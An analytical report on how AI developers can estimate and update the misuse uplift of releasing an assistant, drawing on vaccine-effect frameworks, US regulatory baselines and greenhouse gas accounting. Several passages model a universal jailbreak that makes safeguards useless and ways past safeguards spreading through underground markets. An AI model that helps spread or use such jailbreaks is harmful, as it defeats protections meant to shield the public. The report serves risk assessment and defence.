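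Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the use of AI shifted over that year towards later stages of an attack, which once required technical knowledge. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. This is reasonable evidence that AI extends what unskilled attackers can try. It doesn't establish that they would have stayed out of crime without Claude, and the sample includes only people Anthropic caught.

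Other industry reports mostly describe existing attackers working faster. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) says research from around the Black Hat security conference found that AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks but had not replaced known methods. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes a warning that also concerns automation and scale. None of this evidence isolates the effect of releasing one model, which would require estimating what attackers would have done without it. Attempts to cause severe biological harm are too few for even a crude comparison over time.

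**Outputs and weaknesses become public.** A user may post an assistant's useful answer online, where people who don't use the assistant can read it. Ways to get past its safeguards can spread too. Clymer and colleagues expect this to happen after release, when many more people start looking for weaknesses. People can find and share a weakness without intending any harm. IT-Online's *AI compresses cyberattack timelines, targets ungoverned AI identities* (2026) reports that the security company Sophos found that criminals are bringing AI, including ways past its safeguards, into underground markets.

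Clymer and colleagues note that some weaknesses also affect many companies' models. Releasing one assistant could therefore teach people how to misuse another, and neither developer's fixed-factor estimate would include the resulting harm. These sources support the claim that such knowledge circulates, but they don't quantify how much a model's published answers help people who never use it.

**Defenders use the assistant.** A defence built with the assistant protects against every attacker, including those who don't have the assistant, so total uplift can be negative. In the example, defenders would have to cut the risk after release by about 62% to offset the assistant's help to misusers. Negative uplift here means a real fall in risk, whereas in the base model it came from assuming that misusers would persist with an unhelpful assistant.

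The effect could be largest in cybersecurity, where a model that finds weaknesses can help owners repair them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of DARPA and ARPA-H, two US research agencies that invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI able to find such weaknesses to spread. This is evidence that defenders respond to AI, but the agencies were acting on an expected trend. If they would have invested whether or not a particular assistant was released, the benefits belong in both the scenario with the release and the one without it. An analyst who counted them only in the scenario with the release would understate the uplift.

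**Governments tighten rules.** By the same test, an analyst can count the change in US DNA screening planned for October 2026 as a response to one assistant only by showing that the government would not have made it without that assistant. If the government was responding to AI in general, the control belongs in both scenarios, and the assistant's uplift in the example is 11.5 units instead of 4.5. Governments can also respond slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its consequences.

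**Rivals change their safeguards.** A release could lead a competitor to weaken its protections or bring forward its own model, as in the last row of the table. It could also lead competitors to copy a good safeguard. Some developers' frameworks allow them to relax protections in response to a rival, but that isn't evidence that any company has done so. If the release caused a rival to act, total uplift includes all of the resulting harm, but the rival is still responsible for its own decision. The analyst therefore has to decide how much of that harm to attribute to the first developer.

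### Interference between groups

Randomised trials usually assume "no interference", meaning that treating one person doesn't change another person's results. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, explain that this assumption fails for infectious diseases. A vaccinated person may be less likely to infect others, so vaccination can protect people who never receive it. Help with misuse can spread in a similar way when one person publishes what an AI assistant told them.

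Vaccine researchers have separate names for the resulting effects. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, imagines two populations, one where some people receive a vaccine and one where nobody does. To apply this to misuse, suppose half the misusers use the assistant after its release and the other half never do, but can read its answers online. Ten attempts by users cause 37 units of harm. Ten attempts by non-users cause 20 units, compared with 14 without the release.

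| Effect, in vaccine researchers' terms | Comparison (invented figures, per ten attempts) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users with non-users, both after release | 37 − 20 = 17 units |
| Indirect | Non-users after release with people in a world without the assistant | 20 − 14 = 6 units |
| Total | Users after release with people in a world without the assistant | 37 − 14 = 23 units |
| Overall | Everyone after release with everyone in a world without the assistant | 28.5 − 14 = 14.5 units |

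Total uplift corresponds to the "overall" effect in the table, not the "total" effect. Multiplying the direct effect by one half, the share of misusers who use the assistant, gives only 8.5 units. The other 6 units come from help that reaches everyone, whether or not they use the assistant.

A trial can't detect those 6 units. If it runs after release, both groups can read the published answers, so the effect of those answers cancels out when the researchers compare the groups. If it runs before release, there are no published answers to read. Keeping the groups apart, as Hong and colleagues did, is right for measuring how access affects the person who has it, but it also prevents that access from helping anyone else. A small trial also can't provoke a new law or a change in a rival's safeguards.

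The same problem arises in vaccine trials. Halloran describes the main trial of one COVID-19 vaccine, in which 8 cases occurred in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group of nearly the same size, for an estimated efficacy of 95%. Even a precise comparison of this kind can't show how many infections a vaccination campaign would prevent among unvaccinated people. Estimating that requires comparing several whole populations, because populations also differ for other reasons.

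A developer could in principle release an assistant in some countries months before others and compare the harm in the two groups. This might partly work for a common harm such as online fraud, although the assistant's answers and the attacks both cross borders. It would not work for harms so rare that most countries have none in a year.

Trials are more useful for measuring how an assistant interacts with a control. Robins and Greenland (1992) show in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that randomising exposure alone cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even if every participant experiences both conditions. Randomising the intermediate factor as well allows researchers to estimate the controlled direct effect. Organisers could therefore randomise both whether participants have an assistant and whether they face a simulated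 supplier check. The four groups would correspond to the four cells of the earlier table, at least for success rates. The trial would provide no evidence on how likely a release is to bring about such a check, which depends on governments.

### When safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues simulate one change after release in some detail: the discovery of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. In each run, novices begin attempts at random times spread evenly over the deployment. Before the jailbreak appears, their chances of success follow the curve for the safeguarded assistant. Afterwards, they continue from the point they had reached but progress as quickly as they would with an unprotected assistant. The simulation adds up the expected successes for each day, and the paper combines many runs into a curve of annualized risk.

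In the worked example, a misuser who has spent three months with the safeguarded assistant has a 0.4% chance of success, the same as after a month and a half with the unprotected assistant. If the safeguards fail at that point, three more months raise the chance to 1.5%, the value at four and a half months on the unprotected curve. If the safeguards had kept working, it would have been 1.0%.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix appears to add the earlier progress twice, which would give 1.9% here. If the published curve came from that code, it overstates the risk after the jailbreak, and the risk would take longer to cross the threshold than the curve shows.

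In the published run, the risk climbs quickly after the jailbreak, crosses the threshold at the three-month point, and then levels off above it. The risk would cross the threshold sooner if it started closer to it or if attempts took less time. Clymer and colleagues accept that the developer's one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts. This assumption matters more for the plateau than for the first few weeks, because people who start when they hear of the jailbreak need more than two weeks to cause harm. If these newcomers increased attempts in the worked example by half, the plateau would be 135 units instead of 90. People who had given up close to success are a more immediate concern, because they could return and finish quickly.

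Restricting access after a month would stop the assistant from giving further help, but misusers would keep the answers they had already collected. The risk could therefore stay above its old level for some time.

### Crediting a model with other people's defences

Societal adaptation means changing the rest of society so that a given AI capability does less harm. Bernardi and colleagues argue that developers and governments can't rely only on controlling the models. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups become able to build capable models, some will release them without safeguards, and safeguards on the others can fail or obstruct legitimate research.

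They sort adaptation into three types, each of which affects a different input to the uplift model. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for example through credible punishment, and so mainly reduces the number of attempts. Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, as when a company trains its staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Remedies, such as backup power for a hospital whose electricity supply has been attacked, limit the damage afterwards.

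The argument that adaptation can offset misuse is arithmetically sound. Defences that cut the risk by 70% leave people safer after release than before, even though misusers have a capable assistant. Clymer and colleagues mention that a developer might use this argument to claim its model is safe on net, but they leave it outside their safety case. A harder question is whether a developer may count the benefit of defences that hospitals, suppliers and governments have not yet built.

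Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how widely they spread. Adaptation in this sense is a reason to build defences for whatever models are available, but they don't claim that it justifies releasing another model, which requires a separate argument. They also explain that adaptation may lag because many organisations have to understand the threat, find the money and staff, and sometimes coordinate across borders, while AI may create new problems faster than they can act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

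Even if defenders respond in time, the benefit may not depend on public release. Suppose the developer could give the assistant only to trusted defenders, who would use it to halve every attacker's chance of success. If none of them misused or leaked it, the risk would fall from 14 units to 7. Releasing it to everyone would then raise the risk to 18.5, an increase of 11.5 units. Measuring the increase from the original 14 gives only 4.5, but that Counts defences that restricted access would have provided anyway as a benefit of public release. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release partly because it gives society time to adapt.

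Crediting the developer with government responses also creates a bad incentive. Suppose it released the assistant without safeguards, and the public alarm led to a law so strict that it cut the risk by 85%, from 90 units to 13.5. The total uplift would be minus 0.5 units, compared with 4.5 for the safeguarded assistant and the milder control. The more reckless release would look better because the calculation leaves out the burden on everyone who has to comply with the law.

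A developer should therefore subtract the effect of a defence only if it is already working, the release caused it, and defenders could not have had it without the release. But the developer should include responses that add risk, such as extra attempts, once they are plausible, because it can't undo them after release. Under these rules, the safeguarded assistant in the example has an uplift of 23 units on the day of release, or 41.5 if the developer expects the assistant to draw in another five attempts a year.

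## Building, reporting and updating a baseline

The 23 units of uplift in the worked example apply to one set of conditions on one date. If a developer publishes only the number, readers can't check whether those conditions still hold. The developer can avoid this by working through eight steps and publishing the result of each.

1. State the decision. In the example, the developer is deciding whether to make the safeguarded assistant public for a year from 1 November 2026. It will do so only if the uplift is at most 15 units.
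2. Name the misuser and the harm. The example covers novices who follow one route to one harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so this step may take more work than it seems to.
3. Date the baseline. The evidence describes conditions on 1 October 2026, so the developer has to adjust older figures to that date.
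4. List each external factor with its value, the source of that value and how it will probably change over the year.
5. Mark each factor as fixed, varied or responsive. A fixed factor has a single value, which applies in both scenarios. A varied factor is also equal in both scenarios, but the developer repeats the calculation with other values. A responsive factor differs between the scenarios because the release changes it.
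6. Calculate the risk in each scenario and the uplift, and publish all three.
7. Vary the factors that could change the verdict.
8. Choose the events that will force a new estimate, and a date on which the estimate expires even if none of them happens.

The STREAM standard mainly covers the tests of the model, so the external factors need a table of their own. For the worked example, it could look like this:

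| External factor | Value on 1 October 2026 and source (all invented) | Expected change over the year | Treatment | Event that forces a new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 a year; expert survey | Up to 15 if the release attracts newcomers | Responsive | Police report a sustained rise |
| Time invested | Half of attempts last one month, 5% last twelve; expert survey | None | Fixed | Evidence that people persist for longer |
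| Public information | Average success of 0.14% without the assistant; expert estimates | Improving | Varied | A publication makes a difficult step easier |
| Other AI systems | None that helps with this harm; developer's tests | An open-weight model may appear | Varied | Such a model appears |
| Checks on buyers of a material | None; current law | A bill would halve every chance of success | Varied | The bill passes, takes effect or fails |
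| Damage per success | 1,000 units; past incidents | Backups may cut it to 700 | Varied | Most likely victims adopt backups |

With these values, the uplift is 23 units a year (37 minus 14), which exceeds the limit. The total uplift is 41.5 units if the release attracts five more attempts.

The developer then finds that the assistant would pass if there were 6.5 or fewer attempts a year, or if each success did less than about 650 units of damage. The proposed check on buyers would also be enough, since it would reduce the uplift to 11.5 units. Backups alone would leave the uplift at 16.1, just over the limit. Backups and a 10% fall in attempts would together reduce it to about 14.5, which would pass, but a developer that varied one factor at a time would miss this combination.

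Choosing the events in advance also makes it harder for a developer to re-estimate at once when news lowers its uplift but delay when news raises it. The table includes both events that lower uplift and events that raise it.

### How a dated baseline drifts

Suppose that by April 2027, better public information has doubled every chance of success without the assistant. People who use the assistant do no better than before, because it already gave them the same information. The baseline risk rises from 14 to 28 units, so the uplift falls from 23 to 9, which is within the limit. The absolute risk with the assistant is still 37 units.

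Nine units is the right figure for a release decision in April, because withholding the assistant would then prevent only 9 units of harm a year. But the assistant has not become any safer. Its uplift fell because people without it became more dangerous. Writing the change in uplift as

$$\Delta U = \Delta R_{post} - \Delta R_{none}$$

makes this visible. Here the change is 0 − 14, so all of it comes from the baseline. A developer can claim an improvement only for the part of a fall in $R_{post}$ that its own safeguards produced.

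A rising baseline can also hide weakening safeguards. Suppose that over the same months, people find quicker ways past the safeguards, so that evasion multiplies the time needed by 1.6 instead of 2. The risk with the assistant rises to about 48 units, which is about 20 units above the updated baseline of 28. This uplift is lower than the original 23, even though the safeguards are weaker and the total risk is higher.

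The developer could avoid these effects by freezing the baseline at its October value of 14 units, but this creates other errors:

| Conditions in April 2027 (invented figures) | Risk, no assistant | Risk, assistant with safeguards | Uplift, updated baseline | Uplift, baseline frozen at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change since October | 14 | 37 | 23 | 23 |
| Better public information | 28 | 37 | 9 | 23 |
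| Better public information and weaker safeguards | 28 | 48 | 20 | 34 |
| New defences halve both risks | 7 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

After public information improves, the frozen baseline still gives an uplift of 23 units. A developer that relied on it would withhold the assistant expecting to prevent 23 units of harm, but would prevent only 9. When the world becomes safer, the frozen baseline makes the assistant look better than it is. The new defences reduce the true uplift to 11.5 units, but subtracting the frozen baseline of 14 from 18.5 gives only 4.5. This estimate is 7 units too low because it attributes to the assistant a reduction in harm that the defences would produce without it.

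The frozen column is still useful because it shows how far total risk has moved since a fixed date. That would include gradual accumulation that is hard to see when the baseline is updated. Publishing the baseline risk at each date lets readers calculate both columns.

Before updating the baseline, the developer also has to ask why conditions changed. If the new public information consists of answers that users of the assistant posted online, it would not exist without the assistant, so the baseline should stay at 14 units and the total uplift at 23. The developer may be unable to tell how much of the information came from its own users, and it has an interest in concluding that little of it did. If it can't tell, it could report the uplift under both assumptions, 9 and 23 units.

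### Baseline rules in US regulation

Government economists face a similar problem when they estimate what a new regulation would change. US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003 and replaced in November 2023. The 2003 edition is now in force again. An executive order required the office to revoke the 2023 edition and reinstate the older one, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the change to February 2025.

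Under the 2003 edition, the baseline is the agency's best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed rule. It includes background trends, such as how a market is developing, as well as other regulations and how well people comply with them. An agency may forecast that the future will resemble the present, but its baseline should still reflect the future effects of existing policies. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice makes a large difference, the agency should consider repeating the analysis with each.

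Most of this suits misuse estimates well. Attention to compliance is especially useful, because a law requiring suppliers to check their buyers reduces risk only as far as suppliers obey it. Repeating the analysis with several baselines would also help where the choice of baseline largely determines the result, as it did in the cyber estimates that varied tenfold.

Agencies don't always follow the rule, however. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded agencies' baselines from 2008 to 2010, when the 2003 edition was also in force. The average score was 2.4 out of 5. Of 72 analyses, four scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without evidence or analysis. AI developers would probably do no better under a similar rule unless outsiders checked their baselines.

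### Baseline rules in greenhouse gas accounting

The GHG Protocol's *Policy and Action Standard* sets out how to estimate the effect of a policy on greenhouse gas emissions. Its developers tested it on 27 policies and actions in 20 countries and cities. Its baseline scenario describes the conditions most likely to occur without the policy. This includes trends such as economic growth, and all other policies in force that significantly affect emissions. Where applicable, it also includes policies that a government has adopted but not yet put into effect.

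The GHG Protocol states the constancy assumption more carefully than most of the AI literature does. A factor takes the same value in both scenarios unless the policy affects it, in which case the analyst estimates a separate value for the scenario with the policy. Both kinds of factor may change over time, and analysts must report the values they used, their sources, and whether they assumed that each factor would change. If they can't name a source, they must justify leaving it out.

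A simplified example in the standard shows how easy it is to break this rule. A government plans to subsidise home insulation. Without the subsidy, homes would use 1,000,000 units of gas a year plus 2% for economic growth, producing 204,000 tonnes of emissions. With the subsidy, 30% of homes are expected to cut their gas use by 30%, which reduces total use by 9%. The example leaves the 2% growth out of this case and puts emissions at 182,000 tonnes, so the calculated saving is 22,000 tonnes.

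The calculation applies the 2% growth only to the scenario without the subsidy, although growth is an outside trend that the subsidy doesn't affect. With growth in both scenarios, emissions under the subsidy would be 185,640 tonnes, and the saving would be 18,360 tonnes. The example therefore overstates the forecast saving by about a fifth.

The same example shows how to update a baseline once a policy is in force. The economy grows by 3% instead of the forecast 2%, so the analyst raises the baseline to 206,000 tonnes. This is a good model for misuse estimates because the analyst replaces forecasts of outside trends with what happened, but only for trends that the policy didn't cause.

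It can be difficult to decide which trends would continue without the action being assessed. In a case study in the standard, the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, estimated the effect of Germany's Renewable Energy Act. It assumed that without the Act, solar power would stay at its 2010 level until 2020 and then grow because world prices would have fallen. If German demand under the Act helped to lower those prices, some of that growth depended on the Act. The same doubt arises when a developer assumes that a rival would have released a similar model anyway.

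The GHG Protocol notes that a policy can have effects before it starts, because people may act in anticipation of it. Similarly, if suppliers tighten their checks because a developer has announced an assistant, a baseline dated the day before release would include a response to that release. The developer may therefore need to date the baseline before the announcement.

The rule that analysts include other policies in the baseline carries over only in part to misuse estimates. It prevents two governments from each claiming the same cut in emissions, but including other AI models in a misuse baseline can let several developers each disclaim the same harm. The GHG Protocol also allows analysts to assess related policies as a package. A public body could similarly estimate the combined uplift from all available AI models, which no single developer's estimate would show.

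Using the most likely conditions seems the least suitable rule. Uplift is an expected value, so less likely conditions also matter if they would add a lot of harm. Suppose that, in the worked example, there is an 80% chance of 10 attempts a year and a 20% chance of 30, whether or not the developer releases the assistant. The uplift is 23 units with 10 attempts and 69 with 30. The expected uplift is therefore 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 69 = 32.2 units, 40% more than the uplift at the most likely number of attempts. An analyst should weight the possible conditions by their probability, even if the table gives only the most likely value of each factor.

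### What current AI practice provides

Clymer and colleagues give the most detailed plan for updating a misuse estimate, which includes continued testing and a one-month deadline for repairs. After release, the red team can spend months searching for weaknesses, including on social media and black markets. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers practise their response before deployment.

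These tests keep the evasion cost up to date. The plan doesn't set a timetable for revising the number of attempts, the damage, or the chance of success without the assistant, although the paper's conclusion calls for revisiting assumptions as conditions change. A developer that updated only the evasion cost could therefore estimate 34 units, as in the table above, when the current figure is 20. Consulting experts every month would be expensive, so a reasonable compromise would be to revise the other inputs a few times a year and whenever one of the listed events happens.

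The one-month rule suits some outside changes better than others. Governments usually announce when a law will take effect or lapse, and a developer that forecasts risk a month ahead can prepare for it. Suppose the check on buyers is in force and the assistant adds 11.5 units of risk a year. After six months the check lapses without warning, and the rate doubles to 23 units a year. If the developer restricts access a month later, the uplift for the year is about 7.7 units, well within the limit. This assumes, optimistically, that the restriction ends the added risk immediately.

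Updating a baseline is simpler than agreeing on a shared one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers use several different kinds of baseline. It identifies problems and who is best placed to work on them, but deliberately proposes no solutions. It also excludes monitoring and reporting to keep its scope manageable, so it offers little guidance on maintaining a baseline after release.

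The review sorts open problems by whether they stem from a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of agreed practices. The lack of a shared baseline seems to have more than one of these causes. Researchers disagree about which AI systems a baseline should include, and resolving that will take time, but a developer can state and date its own baseline in the meantime.

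Even a shared baseline would not make estimates fully comparable. The GHG Protocol advises caution when comparing studies by different organisations, because differences in results may come from their methods. A valid comparison also requires the same time period, the same kinds of effects, the same data sources and the same treatment of interactions between policies. Two AI developers that both used "the tools of 2023" as their baseline could get different results if only one counted the extra misuse attempts that a model's release attracted.

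### Caution and false alarms

When evidence is poor, analysts often choose assumptions that are more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. Clymer and colleagues rely on such assumptions throughout their safety case. They also warn that evaluations can become too conservative, which would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

Small cautious adjustments can add up to a large overestimate of uplift. Suppose an analyst raises the number of attempts, the damage per success and every chance of success with the assistant by 25% each, and lowers every chance of success without it by 25%. Together, these changes raise the uplift from 23 units to about 56. With the check on buyers in force, they raise it from 11.5 to about 28, so the developer would withhold an assistant that is comfortably within the 15-unit limit on the analyst's best estimates.

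Re-estimating more often creates more opportunities for error. If each monthly estimate has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46%. Every alarm would start the one-month clock and could lead the developer to restrict a useful product. Staff who have seen several false alarms may also respond more slowly to a real one.

Whether an estimate is cautious also depends on how people will use it. A low estimate of what novices can do without AI is cautious in an uplift calculation, but dangerous for a hospital deciding how much to spend on defences, because it makes the existing threat look smaller.

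The GHG Protocol recommends conservative values when analysts can't practically reduce the uncertainty further, but not as a substitute for data they could collect. It also notes that some purposes call for an unbiased estimate instead. A developer could follow this advice by first running a quick screen with cautious inputs. If the assistant passes with those inputs, more precise estimates would not change the decision. If it fails, the developer can collect better evidence on the inputs that most affect the result, then calculate a best estimate with a range around it.

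The developer can then apply its caution openly, when it makes the decision. Suppose it judges that releasing an assistant that exceeds the limit would be four times as costly as withholding one that doesn't. If $q$ is the probability that the assistant exceeds the limit, withholding has the lower expected cost when

$$4q > 1-q$$

The developer should therefore withhold the assistant if $q$ is above 20%. Others can dispute the factor of four without reconstructing every input.

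This works only if the developer can estimate $q$ with some confidence. For cyberattacks, the developer can at least start from a record of past incidents. For rare biological harms, the probability would come from the same experts whose uncertain judgements made caution necessary, and a figure such as 18% would be too imprecise to justify release. Conservative inputs are easier to defend there, if the developer also publishes its best estimates so that readers can see how much of the result comes from caution.
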